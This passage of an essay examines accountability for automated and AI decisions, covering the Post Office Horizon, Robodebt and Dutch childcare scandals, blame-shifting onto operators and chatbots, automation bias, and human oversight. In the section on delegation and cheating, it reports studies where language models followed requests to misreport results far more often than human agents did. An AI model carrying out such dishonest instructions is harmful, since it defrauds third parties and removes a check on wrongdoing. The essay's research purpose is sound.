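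Under their proposal, certain agents would have to register and might have to hold money or insurance. A court could seize an agent's funds or cancel its registration, after which other businesses would refuse to deal with it. The fund is modeled on the Roman *peculium*, money that an owner let a slave use for business. The owner's liability was limited to the value of the *peculium*.

But such a cap would shield the owner. Suppose the lunch firm's agent is a legal person with $50,000 and the child's care costs $500,000. The parents are $450,000 short, while the firm keeps the money it saved on sauce. Firms would also have a reason to give their riskiest decisions to agents with little money. Leibo and colleagues recognise that owners can profit while others bear the risk, but they blame existing law, under which an owner can argue that he did not control or foresee what the agent did. That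 is a better reason to make owners strictly liable than to make agents legal persons. A law could also require the firm to carry enough insurance without giving its agent that status.

Another weakness in the comparison with ships is that an agent can be copied at almost no cost, while losing a ship is expensive enough to give its owner a strong reason to come to court. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that a punished agent might clone itself and return under a new identity, and they hope registration would make this harder.

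Their case is strongest for agents with no owner. They doubt that requiring every agent to have an owner would be enough, because owners die or hide behind anonymous companies. But a registration system that can cut off a misbehaving agent could also cut off one whose owner has disappeared, preferably before it does any harm. If the authorities can't reach an agent at all, making it a legal person won't help them. If they can reach its money but not its owner, a court should be able to use the money to pay victims.

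Even then, only liability would have passed to the machine. Krook rejects criminal responsibility for agents themselves as impractical, and notes that the law does not currently recognise an AI as having a guilty mind. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that legal personhood for machines could draw attention away from the people who should have prevented the harm. The agent's fund might pay the hospital, but the parents would still need somebody at the firm to explain why nobody had checked the sauce.

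## How organisations disown decisions made with computers

If the parents of the child with the peanut allergy asked the lunch firm for an explanation, they might hear that the agent chose the sauce, a vendor supplied the agent, and the manager followed company policy. All of this could be true without explaining why nobody checked. To surrender responsibility is to let a machine's output stand as the decision when no one can or will answer for it. An institution does this when its procedures put the output into effect by default and nobody with the power to change the result will give reasons for it. An institution that only delegates a task remains able and obliged to check, correct and withdraw the machine.

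### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding anyone accountable for harm done with computers. One is the problem of many hands. Designers, programmers, managers and users all contribute to a system, so each can blame somebody else. Another is the habit of treating bugs, or faults in software, as inevitable. Large programs do nearly always contain faults, but that doesn't excuse a maker who could have found a particular fault or warned people about it.

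People also blame the computer. When a clerk tells a customer that the computer made a mistake, the conversation tends to stop there because the customer can't question a computer. The remaining barrier is ownership without liability, in which companies claim full property rights over their software but refuse responsibility for what it does.

Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, apply the same barriers to machine learning, in which programs learn from examples. Instead of blaming a bug, a supplier may describe a wrong answer as part of the expected error rate, which does not explain why anyone thought that rate acceptable.

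### The Post Office's missing money

The British Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches in 1999. Horizon recorded each sale and payment and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should hold. If the postmaster who ran the branch counted less than that, the system showed a shortfall. Horizon was conventional software with no machine learning. Some of the shortfalls it showed were false. At Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015, a screen froze while a worker was recording a transfer of £8,000 in cash. The worker kept pressing Enter, and Horizon recorded the transfer repeatedly, which created a false shortfall of £24,000.

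The Post Office treated shortfalls as debts that postmasters owed under their contracts. It also investigated postmasters for theft and false accounting, and in England and Wales it prosecuted them itself. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), in the only volume of its report published so far, finds that the Post Office for years maintained the fiction that Horizon's data were always accurate.

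The courts made this easier. Since 2000, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody produces evidence that it wasn't. The Post Office and Horizon's supplier, Fujitsu, held the records that might have provided such evidence. BCS (2025), a professional body for computing, is among the organisations that want this presumption reviewed. Many defendants pleaded guilty to false accounting in the hope of avoiding prison, and their convictions then seemed to confirm Horizon's figures.

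Postmasters complained about false data almost as soon as Horizon arrived. Some Fujitsu employees had known before then that the software could produce false losses, and the inquiry is satisfied that senior Post Office staff knew this or should have known it. According to Computer Weekly's *Post Office executive told to report false bill of health*, the inquiry heard that an internal review in 2010 was designed to clear the software. The postmasters won only in 2019, when a High Court judge accepted the main claims of about 555 of them who had sued together.

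By then courts across the United Kingdom had convicted roughly 1,000 people on evidence from Horizon. Thousands more had paid for losses that never happened, and some went bankrupt. Families attribute 13 suicides to Horizon. The inquiry could not determine whether Horizon caused them but considers it a real possibility.

The government has since paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Individuals have been slower to answer for what they did. In late November 2026 the police were focusing on 15 suspects and had interviewed 12 of them, but prosecutors had not yet decided whether to charge anyone, according to Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*. The inquiry's account of who knew what is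 late partly because the inquiry must first let the people it intends to criticise respond, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026). That is fair to them, but it means that many victims have received money before a full explanation. Their experience shows why it matters to distinguish responsibility from liability. People so often confuse the two that Nissenbaum stressed answerability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

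### Robodebt and the number 26

The Australian scheme known as Robodebt ran from 2015 to 2019 and claimed money back from people who had received social security benefits. It compared the annual income employers had reported to the tax office with the income recipients had reported to the benefits agency each fortnight. When the figures differed and the recipient did not explain why, the system could divide the annual figure by 26 and assume the person had earned the same amount every fortnight.

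That assumption is false for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a woman earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of a year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the second half.

| | Fortnights | Actual income per fortnight | Averaged income per fortnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In work** | 13 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| **On benefits** | 13 | $0 | $1,000 |

Under a simplified rule, her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight. Averaging would then make it look as though the agency had overpaid her by $450 in each of 13 fortnights, and she would get a demand for $5,850 that she did not owe.

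The official inquiry's report, as quoted by Self-Employed Australia, describes a plan to apply this process to 866,857 possible overpayments. By Christmas 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, the journal of a lawyers' society. The agency let the system's figure stand as the decision unless recipients could prove it wrong, sometimes with payslips from jobs they had left years before.

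Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be lawful. Recipients and frontline staff objected once it was running. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The tribunal did not publish such rulings, so other recipients could not easily learn of them. The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced the debts to zero, and Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologised, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision* (2024) recounts.

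Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the scheme's unlawful debts at $1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people. Two mothers testified that their sons had killed themselves after receiving demands.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) blamed many people. The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* reports that its head, Catherine Holmes, accused officials of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's illegality. She also found that Morrison, who proposed the scheme as minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled about whether it needed new legislation. He denies this. A sealed chapter referred individuals for possible civil or criminal action, according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023). A separate review found that 12 current or former public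 servants had broken their code of conduct. Those still in government jobs faced penalties such as fines and demotions.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive help with childcare costs in advance, and the tax authority checks afterwards whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 the authority used a machine learning model that scored each application for the risk that it was wrong or fraudulent. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores, but they could not see why the model had picked them. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* notes that the model treated foreign nationality as a risk factor. The Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

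The model selected whom to check, but people decided what happened next. Officials read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit if they could not document a small part of their own contribution. A missing receipt could therefore leave a parent owing tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until October 2019. Officials needed no algorithm when, in one notorious investigation, they stopped payments to hundreds of families because they suspected the families' childminding agency.

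The national ombudsman criticised that investigation in 2017. The same year, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the tax authority, wrote in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not act on her advice. Lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament kept pursuing the matter. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice and blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts.

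Many parents lost their homes or jobs, and some lost custody of their children, although nobody has established how often the debts were the cause. The government has recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims and promised each at least €30,000. In January 2021 the cabinet resigned over the scandal. But prosecutors declined to pursue the tax authority, and Mark Rutte, who had been prime minister throughout, led the next government.

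### How much machine learning mattered

Only the Dutch scandal involved machine learning. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* recounts that Australian officials had hoped to use AI for Robodebt, but the national science agency warned that the data might not be good enough. The officials used fixed rules instead, and the commission called the resulting system "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

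An organisation can therefore hand responsibility to entirely predictable software. Anyone can understand division by 26, and several people pointed out what was wrong with it, so making a system understandable is not enough if nobody in charge has to respond to objections. Machine learning can still make matters worse by making decisions harder to explain. An Australian official could have explained the averaging in a minute, but a Dutch official could not have told a parent why the tax authority had singled her out.

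These cases became famous because they went badly wrong and somebody eventually investigated. They show how institutions disown decisions but not how often they do it.

### The person nearest the machine

Organisations can also disown a decision by blaming an employee. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. This protects the technology and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* gives an example from Detroit, where a false face match led police to arrest a woman who was eight months pregnant. The police chief blamed poor investigative work rather than the software. He may have been partly right, since a careful detective would have doubted the match,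 and the study accepts that such explanations are sometimes valid.

The best-known test of Elish's idea is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A self-driving test car owned by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road. Rafaela Vasquez was sitting behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software variously classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. It could not classify anyone crossing away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian. Uber had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving.

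The investigators nevertheless gave Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. They concluded that she had been looking at her phone and would probably have had time to react if she had watched the road. They listed Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. Uber had recently cut the number of people in each car from two to one, although it is well known that people stop paying attention to a machine when they rarely have to intervene. A county prosecutor decided that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

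Elish's term describes the outcome well, because the courts punished only the person with the least say over the car's design. It fits less well if it implies that Vasquez was innocent, since she could have braked and watching the road was her job. It was unfair that the people who made her lapse likely and deadly were not similarly held to account. NEBHE, an American higher education body, warns more generally that a search for one culprit can hide the faults of a group and make that person a scapegoat.

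In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash in Florida in 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla with its Autopilot driver assistance switched on. He dropped his phone and reached for it, and the car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. McGee admitted that he was at fault. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame, especially as his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million to punish the company. Tesla said it would appeal.

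The victims' lawyers had argued that Tesla's marketing encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much and that the company let people use it on roads it was not designed for. The jury could therefore hold the company responsible for making carelessness more likely without excusing the careless driver. In the Tempe case, Uber settled with Herzberg's family within days, so no jury considered how to divide the blame.

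### Blaming the chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused him the money.

Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, where Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. In its February 2024 decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal said the airline was in effect calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this a remarkable argument. That phrase is the tribunal's summary, although many later accounts attribute it to the airline. The tribunal held that Air Canada was responsible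 for everything on its website and that customers had no reason to check one page against another. Moffatt won about C$812, including interest and fees.

The decision does not bind any court, and the tribunal did not have to decide whether the chatbot used machine learning. But the decision is a good answer both to blaming the computer and to the fourth of Nissenbaum's barriers, because the airline that benefited from the chatbot also had to take responsibility for its answers.

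Workday, an American company whose software screens job applicants, has tried a more plausible defence. When applicants sued it, alleging that its software discriminated against them, Workday replied that it only supplied a tool and that employers made the hiring decisions. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that the case could go ahead, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling means that a company whose software rejects applicants cannot always escape a lawsuit by saying that its customers are responsible, though it did not establish that anyone discriminated.

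### A true gap or an evasion

In all three public scandals, people who could have stopped the harm had the information they needed or could have got it by asking, so none is close to a responsibility gap in the philosophers' sense. Fujitsu's staff knew about Horizon's errors, Australian lawyers doubted averaging before the scheme started, and Palmen told her superiors in writing that parents deserved compensation.

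Evasion is therefore a better description, though it doesn't apply to everyone involved. A helpline worker or junior prosecutor may honestly have believed that Horizon was accurate because the Post Office kept telling them so. It can also be very hard to prove years later who knew what. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme had to rely heavily on emails and briefings because direct evidence was scarce, and it recommended standards for recording important decisions. Better records can help identify a culprit, but they can't help where there is none, although the two situations may seem much the same to a victim.

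One objection is that human bureaucracies behave in the same way. In the Windrush scandal, which became public in 2018, British officials wrongly treated long-settled migrants from the Caribbean and elsewhere as illegal immigrants. Some lost jobs, homes or medical care, and no algorithm was to blame. Officials are also prone to error and prejudice, and *Responsibility and automated decision making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) points out that computers often reproduce such prejudice because they rely on records of past human decisions.

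Computers did not create this kind of evasion, and replacing them with clerks would not end it, but they do make it easier in some ways. One faulty rule can produce 20,000 letters in a week, before the first complaints have reached anyone senior. The law also gave judges a reason to trust Horizon that they would not have had with a human bookkeeper, whom a defence lawyer could have questioned. On the other hand, software leaves traces, and Fujitsu's internal log of known errors was some of the best evidence the postmasters had in 2019. Officials working from memory might have left nothing comparable.

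The Australian commission proposed that people should have a clear way to challenge automated decisions, that departments should explain such systems in plain language, and that independent experts should be able to examine the rules. A human bureaucracy could usefully adopt the same measures. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney thinks that such reforms protect individuals better but do little about the deeper reasons governments adopt harmful systems. His doubt is reasonable, since Robodebt began as a way to save money and governments are still under pressure to do so.

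### What makes a challenge succeed

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* compared 43 cases in which people made specific demands of those responsible for an AI system. Four were resolved in the year they began. In 2020, for example, British students forced the government to withdraw an algorithm that had set their A-level exam grades. The same year, Stanford University came under pressure and withdrew a formula that had reserved only seven of its first 5,000 Covid vaccines for trainee doctors. The harm in these cases was immediate and easy to trace to a particular decision, and the institution had an easy alternative, such as using teachers' grades.

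Challenges to a method can fail when the institution keeps the method secret. Idaho calculated care budgets for disabled people with a formula that it called a trade secret. The people whose budgets it had cut switched to arguing that they had no fair chance to contest the cuts, which didn't require proving the formula inaccurate. In 2017 they won a settlement that required the state to replace the formula, but it had still not fully done so by 2026.

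A good legal case also achieves little if nobody can enforce the result. Several European regulators have fined Clearview AI, an American company that collects photographs of faces from the web, but it has largely avoided paying because it has no office or assets in the European Union. Authors who accused Anthropic of using pirated books, by contrast, could rely on American copyright law and a court with power over the company, and obtained a $1.5 billion settlement.

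The study covers only disputes that attracted public attention, so it can't show how often challenges succeed, and it does not claim that any one factor guarantees success. But the factors it identifies help explain why Moffatt won in little more than a year. He had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, a loss he could state in dollars, one company to sue and a tribunal that was cheap to use. The first postmasters to complain also knew how much money they had lost and whom to blame, but the Post Office and Fujitsu had the records, and many postmasters believed for years that they were the only ones with a problem.

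## What relying on machines does to human judgement

People can stop checking a machine without encouragement from their employer, and often without noticing. Suppose a pharmacist uses software that warns her when two drugs are dangerous together. Even if it misses one warning, her reliance on it is justified if she has good evidence that it catches more dangerous combinations than she would, and if she would reconsider if that evidence changed.

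Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss problems the machine doesn't flag. A pharmacist shows this bias if she fills a prescription that looks wrong to her because her software gave no warning. She has lost skill if, after years of using the software, she can no longer spot dangerous drug combinations without it. She has let it lower her moral standards if she sets it to recommend the most profitable remedies, even though she would be ashamed to push them on customers herself.

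Trusting software too much and losing skill can occur separately. A new user may trust the software too much on her first day, before any of her skill has decayed. A longtime user may have lost the skill and still be right to rely on the software because it works very well.

### Why automation leaves people the hardest work

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, explains how automation can make an operator's job harder. Engineers automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, but they leave the operators whatever they can't work out how to automate. The operators' remaining job is usually to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong.

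An operator who takes over needs more skill than usual, because the plant is probably behaving strangely. But physical skills deteriorate without use, and people forget knowledge they rarely apply. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what was happening. An operator who has to respond to an alarm immediately doesn't have that time.

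It is also hard to monitor an automated system, much as the Uber test driver in Tempe had to do. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. And if a computer is used because it makes decisions faster and better than a person, no person can check those decisions as it makes them.

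Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to practise. She recommended that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because an automatic controller can compensate for a growing fault and hide it until the fault is out of control.

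Her paper is an argument built on earlier studies, not an experiment, and some of it applies only where people must act within minutes, so not to a lawyer who has an afternoon to check a contract drafted by AI. She also reported a concern that applies more widely, that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. The same could happen in any profession whose juniors learn from routine work that AI now does.

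### Following a machine that is wrong

Early experiments on automation bias used simulated cockpits. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues gave some students a computer aid that was usually right. When it failed to point out an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid and had to watch the instruments.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a study of people using a chatbot, defines "cognitive surrender" as adopting a machine's answer with minimal scrutiny. It contrasts this with cognitive offloading, in which a person gives the machine part of the work but keeps thinking. Cognitive surrender concerns a person's own reasoning, so it differs from an institution's surrender of responsibility.

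Participants attempted seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

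People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time. Across all three experiments, with 1,372 participants, the figure was 73.2%. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was not. Access also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

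The 79.8% figure overstates the damage, because the chatbot's wrong answers were ones that many people reach by themselves. People consulted it on 52.8% of the puzzles it got wrong, so they followed its wrong answer on about 42% of those puzzles (0.528 × 0.798). Yet their accuracy was only 14 percentage points lower than that of people working alone. If the advice affected only those who followed it, they would otherwise have answered correctly in roughly a third of the cases where they followed it. Shaw and Nave also count everyone who followed a wrong answer as having surrendered, including anyone who had already reached that answer before seeing the chatbot's.

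Participants had no reason to suspect that the chatbot had been sabotaged, so it was not foolish to trust it. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. Their third experiment, with 450 people, is more informative because some participants learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants also earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and accepted slightly more of the right advice. They were better at telling good advice from bad, but still followed wrong advice more than half of the time.

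The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it can't show which helped. All three experiments used short puzzles, tiny stakes and a model that is now old. They are good evidence that people readily accept a chatbot's answer when little depends on it, but much weaker evidence about a doctor deciding how to treat a patient.

### Doctors who had grown used to AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen. They switched it on for some days and off for others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three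 months after.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The study was observational, and the total number of examinations rose over the same period, from 795 to 1,382, because Poland suspended its screening programme and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the extra work could explain the lower detection rate. He also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

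Bainbridge's explanation, lack of practice, fits this case poorly because these doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without the software. A change in how they paid attention is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on the software made doctors less focused when it was off, and they cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while using such software. Such a habit might disappear much faster than doctors could regain a lost skill.

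A Norwegian trial gives some support to this explanation. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of such software. They measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
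|---|---|---|---|
| **Six experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **Seven less experienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, so its effect may fade once they stop using it altogether.

The Norwegian trial can't rule out a modest loss of skill. Its result for the experienced doctors is consistent with a fall to about 23%, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. The claim that AI is already making doctors less skilled therefore depends on a single result, which may have another explanation.

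### Cheating through a machine

People who would not lie themselves may let a machine lie for them. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had 597 people report ten rolls of a die for money. A reported one earned 1 cent and a reported six earned 6 cents. Some people reported the rolls themselves, while others told a simple program how to report them.

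| How people reported the rolls | What they had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| **By themselves** | Type in each roll | About 95% |
| **By giving rules** | State which number the program should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| **By choosing training examples** | Pick one of three sets of sample reports, from fully honest to all sixes | About 50% |
| **By setting a goal** | Turn a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

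A second experiment with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar figures.

Köbis and colleagues explain this by the moral cost of cheating, the discomfort of seeing oneself as dishonest. Someone who writes a rule to report every roll of one as a six has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. This explains why the dial produced more cheating than the rules did, but not why people who had to write rules were less honest than those who reported for themselves, a difference the researchers had not expected. The study also used a strict measure, counting any dial setting short of full accuracy as dishonest.

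In another experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a language model. By their own account, they asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, and there was no good evidence that they asked the model to cheat more often than the human. In this experiment and a similar one about paying tax, human agents obeyed only about 25% to 40% of requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models obeyed about 60% to 95% of these requests. Replacing a human assistant with a machine can therefore remove someone who might have refused.

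The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are all old now, and newer ones may refuse more often. Nobody could earn more than 60 cents in the first experiment. The die game had no obvious victim, but the tax game did, because the tax went to the Red Cross.

Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more cooperation when people delegated to artificial agents in a game where a group must contribute to avoid a shared loss. It also cites an experiment in which people who delegated to other people tended to choose agents who would give the least away, so delegation can lower standards even without a machine. The die experiments suggest that it matters a great deal whether people have to state exactly what they want done.

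### People who reject good advice

Some people make the opposite mistake and rely on machines too little. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even when it forecast better than a human. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that people gave more weight to advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, which they called "algorithm appreciation". The two findings are compatible because Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that aversion may be one reason the experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the software. Some endoscopists found its alert sound disturbing.

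*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, teams of a person and an AI system did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. MIT Sloan (2024) reported that the teams often fell short when making decisions but showed more promise in creative work.

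Two of the experiments suggest why. People identified birds in photographs correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people managed 55%, the AI 73% and the two together only 69%. The people identifying birds apparently knew enough to tell when to overrule the AI, but those judging reviews were hardly better than chance on their own and could not tell, so overruling it mostly added mistakes.

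These experiments predate nearly all of today's language models, but later ones found the same problem. In a 2024 trial with 50 American doctors, those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored about 92%. Many of the doctors had little practice with chatbots, so training might have helped them. The Norwegian trial had more encouraging results for beginners, who found noticeably more polyps with the software than without it.

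### Getting people to check

Having a machine explain its answers can worsen the over-reliance that explanations are meant to reduce. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviews evidence that detailed explanations can overload people and make them more likely to accept a recommendation without checking it. Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the machine's seems to work better. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that measures of this type reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants liked the most effective versions least.

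Checking also takes effort. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions and then had to check the computer as well. An employer who wants staff to check AI therefore has to give them time for it. Feedback like that in Shaw and Nave's third experiment is harder to provide at work. A doctor, for example, may not learn for years that she missed a growth.

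Dishonesty needs other remedies. For the models that Köbis and colleagues tested, the most effective was an explicit ban on false reports at the end of each request, which worked much better than reminders about fairness and integrity. Such bans are awkward for developers, who would have to anticipate each type of cheating. The researchers also recommend avoiding controls that let people claim ignorance of what the machine will do, and keeping the option not to delegate. After trying the task both themselves and by delegating it, 74% of participants said they would rather do such tasks themselves in future.

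### Which skills are worth keeping

An advocate may reply that lost skills don't matter as long as the machines keep working, and for many skills this is right. Few people can now do long division quickly, and hardly anybody is worse off for it. Calculators are cheap and extremely reliable, and if one breaks, its owner can usually wait until she finds another.

Even in arithmetic, the effect of relying on a machine depends on when a person starts. Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, argues that a calculator takes nothing from an adult who can already add, but harms a child who uses it to avoid learning how. The child will need a sense of numbers to learn algebra, or to notice that a misplaced decimal point has made a dose of medicine ten times too large. People therefore have good reason to keep the skills they need to learn other things or recognise a machine's mistakes,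 even if they never do the full calculation by hand again.

Manual flying is also worth keeping because a pilot can't stop the aircraft while she looks for help. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew put the aircraft into a stall and never recovered, and all 228 people on board died. Investigators found that the pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude.

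Pilots don't lose all their skills equally fast. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. An airline that wants to preserve the skills most at risk should therefore have pilots practise this mental work as well as handling the controls.

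Colonoscopy is closer to arithmetic in one respect, because a clinic whose software fails can usually postpone the examination. Patients would therefore have little reason to mind doctors becoming worse at working alone if doctors with the software found far more adenomas than they once had without it. The Polish figures don't show such a gain. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the software on, more than the 22.4% on days without it but no better than the 28.4% before it arrived.

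## What human oversight must include to count as control

A clinic where a doctor works alongside the software, or an office where an official approves each of a program's decisions, can truthfully say that a human oversees the machine. Whether that person controls anything depends on what she knows, how much time she has and what happens when she objects.

### Approving, intervening and setting policy

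Suppose a benefits office uses a program to decide claims. A caseworker who must approve each decision before it takes effect is "in the loop". A supervisor who monitors decisions as they are issued, and can reverse one or halt the program, is "on the loop". A director who decides which claims the program may handle, but sees no individual case, is "over the loop".

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes case-by-case approval as the strongest but slowest form of control, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when there are many cases. It recommends combining forms of control according to what is at stake. In the benefits office, a caseworker might have to approve only claims for large sums and claims from vulnerable people, while the supervisor monitors the rest.

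Combining them also makes sense because people in different positions notice different problems. A caseworker may see from a claimant's letter why his earnings look odd. A supervisor with monthly totals can see something the caseworker can't, that the program refuses women more often than men. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe a similar division of work in a hospital, where a radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient, a system designer watches for falling accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer can insist on retraining the model.

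### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give the best-known account of what control requires. They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, because that person might only press a button whenever a light goes on. They set two conditions for control, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the whole system, including the people who work with it, responds to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, so that its behaviour would change if they did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It gave good results until someone showed it a husky in the snow. Similarly, a benefits program that refused every claim with a missing form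 could be right most of the time and still refuse an honest claimant whose form got lost in the post.

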